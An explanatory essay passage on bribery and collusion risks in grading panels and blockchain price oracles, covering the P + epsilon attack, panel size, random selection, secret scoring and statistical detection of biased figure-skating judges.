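However, when graders are rewarded for agreeing with the median, any grade on the scale can be an equilibrium if everyone expects it. An ordinary median already has bad equilibria. For example, five graders might all write 3 for a performance they think deserves an 8. One grader who writes 8 instead doesn't change the result, but he loses nothing by telling the truth. If each grader earns €10 for being within half a point of the median, he loses the €10.

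The reward for agreement also penalises a grader who notices a fault that everyone else missed, because he would earn more by writing what he expects his colleagues to write.

Buterin described a subtler danger, which he called micro-cheating. Users who would profit from a higher price can raise their answers slightly while staying inside the middle half. Others may expect this and raise theirs too, so that they still get paid. He suggested rounding the price, or defining it so precisely that most honest answers are identical. The drawback of rounding, as with any coarse scale, is that nudges work less often but move the result further when they do. He also suggested including users with opposing interests.

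### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buterin realised in 2014 that a user could announce a false answer and offer a tiny bribe to anyone who gave it. He thought this would fail in practice because people would still expect the truth to win. Andrew Miller then devised a stronger attack. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes it for a yes-or-no question, and it works the same way when graders choose between two grades.

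Suppose five graders each earn €10 for matching the median. The honest grade is 8, and a briber wants a 3. He promises to pay anyone who writes 3 €11 if the median is 8, and nothing if the median is 3. Here is what a grader earns when his own grade doesn't decide the result.

| | He writes 8 | He writes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel writes 8 | €10 | €11 |
| Most of the panel writes 3 | €0 | €10 |

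Writing 3 pays better in both cases. A grader who is sure the attack will fail should still write 3, because the briber will then owe him €11. If all five reason like this, the median is 3, the organiser pays the rewards and the briber pays nothing.

The briber must convince the graders that he could pay. If the attack fails, at most two of the five graders have written 3, so he risks paying up to 2 × €11 = €22. With 101 graders, he risks paying up to 50 × €11 = €550.

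The graders could take the briber's money without giving him the grade he wants. If exactly two write 3 and three write 8, the median is 8, and the two collect €11 each from the briber. None of the other three would earn more by switching to 3, because the median would then be 3 and he would still get €10. Buterin discusses a version of this defence in which graders choose at random, with the odds slightly in favour of the truth. He concludes that it would break down, because each grader would earn more by always taking the bribe. The version with fixed roles avoids this problem but requires exact coordination, because if four graders write 8, each of them could earn more by switching.

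Deposits make the attack harder. If everyone in the minority loses a €1,000 deposit, the briber has to promise more than €1,010 to each grader who writes 3, and with 101 graders he must show that he could pay over €50,000. He still pays nothing if he succeeds. Deposits also increase the penalty for an honest grader who disagrees with the panel. Buterin considered letting each round of voting decide who earned the previous round's rewards, but a briber who was expected to corrupt one future round could undermine all the rounds before it.

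Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, finds the same weakness in other systems that reward people for siding with the majority, including the one that secures Bitcoin. He acknowledges that Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are honest that attackers doubt they would succeed.

Bribers can now make believable promises more easily. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working programs that offer bribes to Ethereum's validators, the participants who vote on which transactions are valid. One program buys their votes. Another pays them to leave, with an optimal bribe calculated at about $34,000 per validator. These programs target validators rather than graders, but they remove the problem of trust that makes ordinary bribery difficult.

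Designers of later price feeds have looked for incentives other than rewards for agreement. *A Smart Contract Oracle for Approximating Real-World, Real Number Values* (George and Lesaege, 2019) describes Maker, whose digital currency follows the dollar. Maker takes the median of prices from trusted sources, such as large exchanges. Holders of a related token choose these sources, and they have reason to choose well because the token's value depends on the currency working.

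In George and Lesaege's own design, each person submits a range and a deposit. If two ranges don't overlap, a separate panel decides whether the true value is above or below a point between them, and people whose ranges exclude the final answer lose their deposits. If the panel is always right, one honest participant is enough to get an accurate answer. But George and Lesaege suggest using panels such as those of Kleros, a dispute-settling system that rewards jurors for agreeing with one another. A briber could then make his conditional offer to the jurors instead.

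### Panel size, random selection and recusal

Adding graders to a panel forces a briber to buy more of them, but it may also lower the price of each. To overturn a unanimous panel, a briber needs five graders out of nine, or 51 out of 101. Newman shows in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that the price falls in this way for the people who run a blockchain. When power is spread among many small participants, each one's choice hardly affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others, so each will accept a smaller bribe.

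The same reasoning applies to graders who care only about the result. Suppose a grader would pay €100 to stop a bad item passing, and each of his colleagues has a 60 per cent chance of voting against it. His vote matters only if the others split evenly. The chance of this is 35 per cent on a panel of five and 1 per cent on a panel of 101, so the smallest bribe he should accept falls from about €35 to about €1. If every grader reasons this way, bribing a majority costs about €104 on the small panel (three bribes) and about €53 on the large one (51 bribes). Better reasons to expect a large panel to be safer are that real graders also care about their honesty and reputation, and that each extra person the briber approaches might report him.

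Random selection helps if the organiser draws the panel shortly before the event, because the briber then has little time to approach those selected. If he instead pays 20 judges in a pool of 100 before the organiser draws a panel of nine, the bribed judges form a majority only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Random selection gives no protection against a public offer like Miller's, which anyone on the panel can accept without the briber knowing who they are.

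After 2002, the ISU used chance in a less helpful way. Twelve judges marked each performance, and the system dropped three judges' marks at random. Zitzewitz points out that this essentially adds a random number to the average of all twelve. The statistician John Emerson found one case in which the random choice had changed who won a medal.

Recusal, which bars judges from marking their compatriots, removes direct favouritism. Acrobatic gymnastics uses it in finals, but Braeunig notes that it is impractical in competitions where most of the judges' countries have athletes. Excluding an unusually strict or lenient judge also changes an athlete's score for reasons unrelated to bias. Recusal doesn't prevent vote trading, because the judge who delivers the favour is from a different country than the athlete.

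### Secret or published grades

Secret grades should make trades and bribes harder to enforce. If Ben can't see Ana's grade, she can break her promise without his knowing. After the 2002 scandal, the ISU used this argument when it stopped revealing which judge had given which score. Secrecy also prevents journalists and researchers from checking the judges.

According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 with 23 from 2002 to 2004. Because he could no longer tell which judge gave which mark, he measured how much a skater gained overall from having a compatriot on the panel. He found that judging biases grew by about 20 per cent after the change. He recommends publishing each judge's scores.

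By contrast, the figures in Braeunig's review show the effect of a compatriot judge falling from 17.8 per cent of the standard deviation of scores under the old system to 13.7 per cent under the new one. The ISU had replaced its whole scoring system, so the standard deviation may have changed too, and neither comparison isolates the effect of secrecy.

Braeunig also concludes that vote trading adds little to ordinary favouritism, because these percentages are at the low end of the estimates for individual judges. That comparison is probably unfair, because if 13.7 per cent is the effect on the average of nine judges, a compatriot judge acting alone would need a bias of 123 per cent of the standard deviation to produce it, far above the usual range.

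Publishing scores seems to have reduced favouritism in ski jumping. A 2024 study found no similar effect in figure skating, but it didn't account for differences in judges' leniency. On balance, the evidence has not shown that secrecy brings the benefits predicted in theory. An organiser who still fears that bribers will use published grades to check that they got what they paid for could give the full records to an independent review board, as Emerson has also recommended.

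### Looking for patterns

One judge's favouritism becomes visible with enough data. If it amounts to a fifth of a standard deviation, the average over 100 scores should differ from zero by about two standard errors. A bias of half a standard deviation needs only about 16 scores to show up as clearly. Dumoulin and Mercier develop methods for this kind of monitoring in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*. They mention two Chinese judges whom the ISU suspended over suspected favouritism at the 2018 Olympics.

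Trades are harder to find. An organiser can check whether two judges are each unusually generous to the other's compatriots, even when the favours occur at different events. But 500 judges form almost 125,000 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in a thousand would flag about 125 innocent pairs. A suspicious pattern is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a trade.

If judges' accuracy is measured against the median, a coalition that controls the median will look accurate. Braeunig also warns that strict monitoring may lead judges to give the scores they expect from their colleagues, just as a payment for agreement would. Gymnastics has used separate reference judges as a benchmark, but in artistic gymnastics they proved no more accurate than the ordinary judges.

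Monitoring also depends on who appoints the judges. In Zitzewitz's data, ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased judges for the Olympics, while national skating federations picked the most biased. Judges appear to have responded, since ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor competitions, where they were still hoping for an Olympic place, and skating judges showed more. This compares only two sports, which differ in many other ways, but it suggests that organisations that benefit from judges' bias should not choose the judges.
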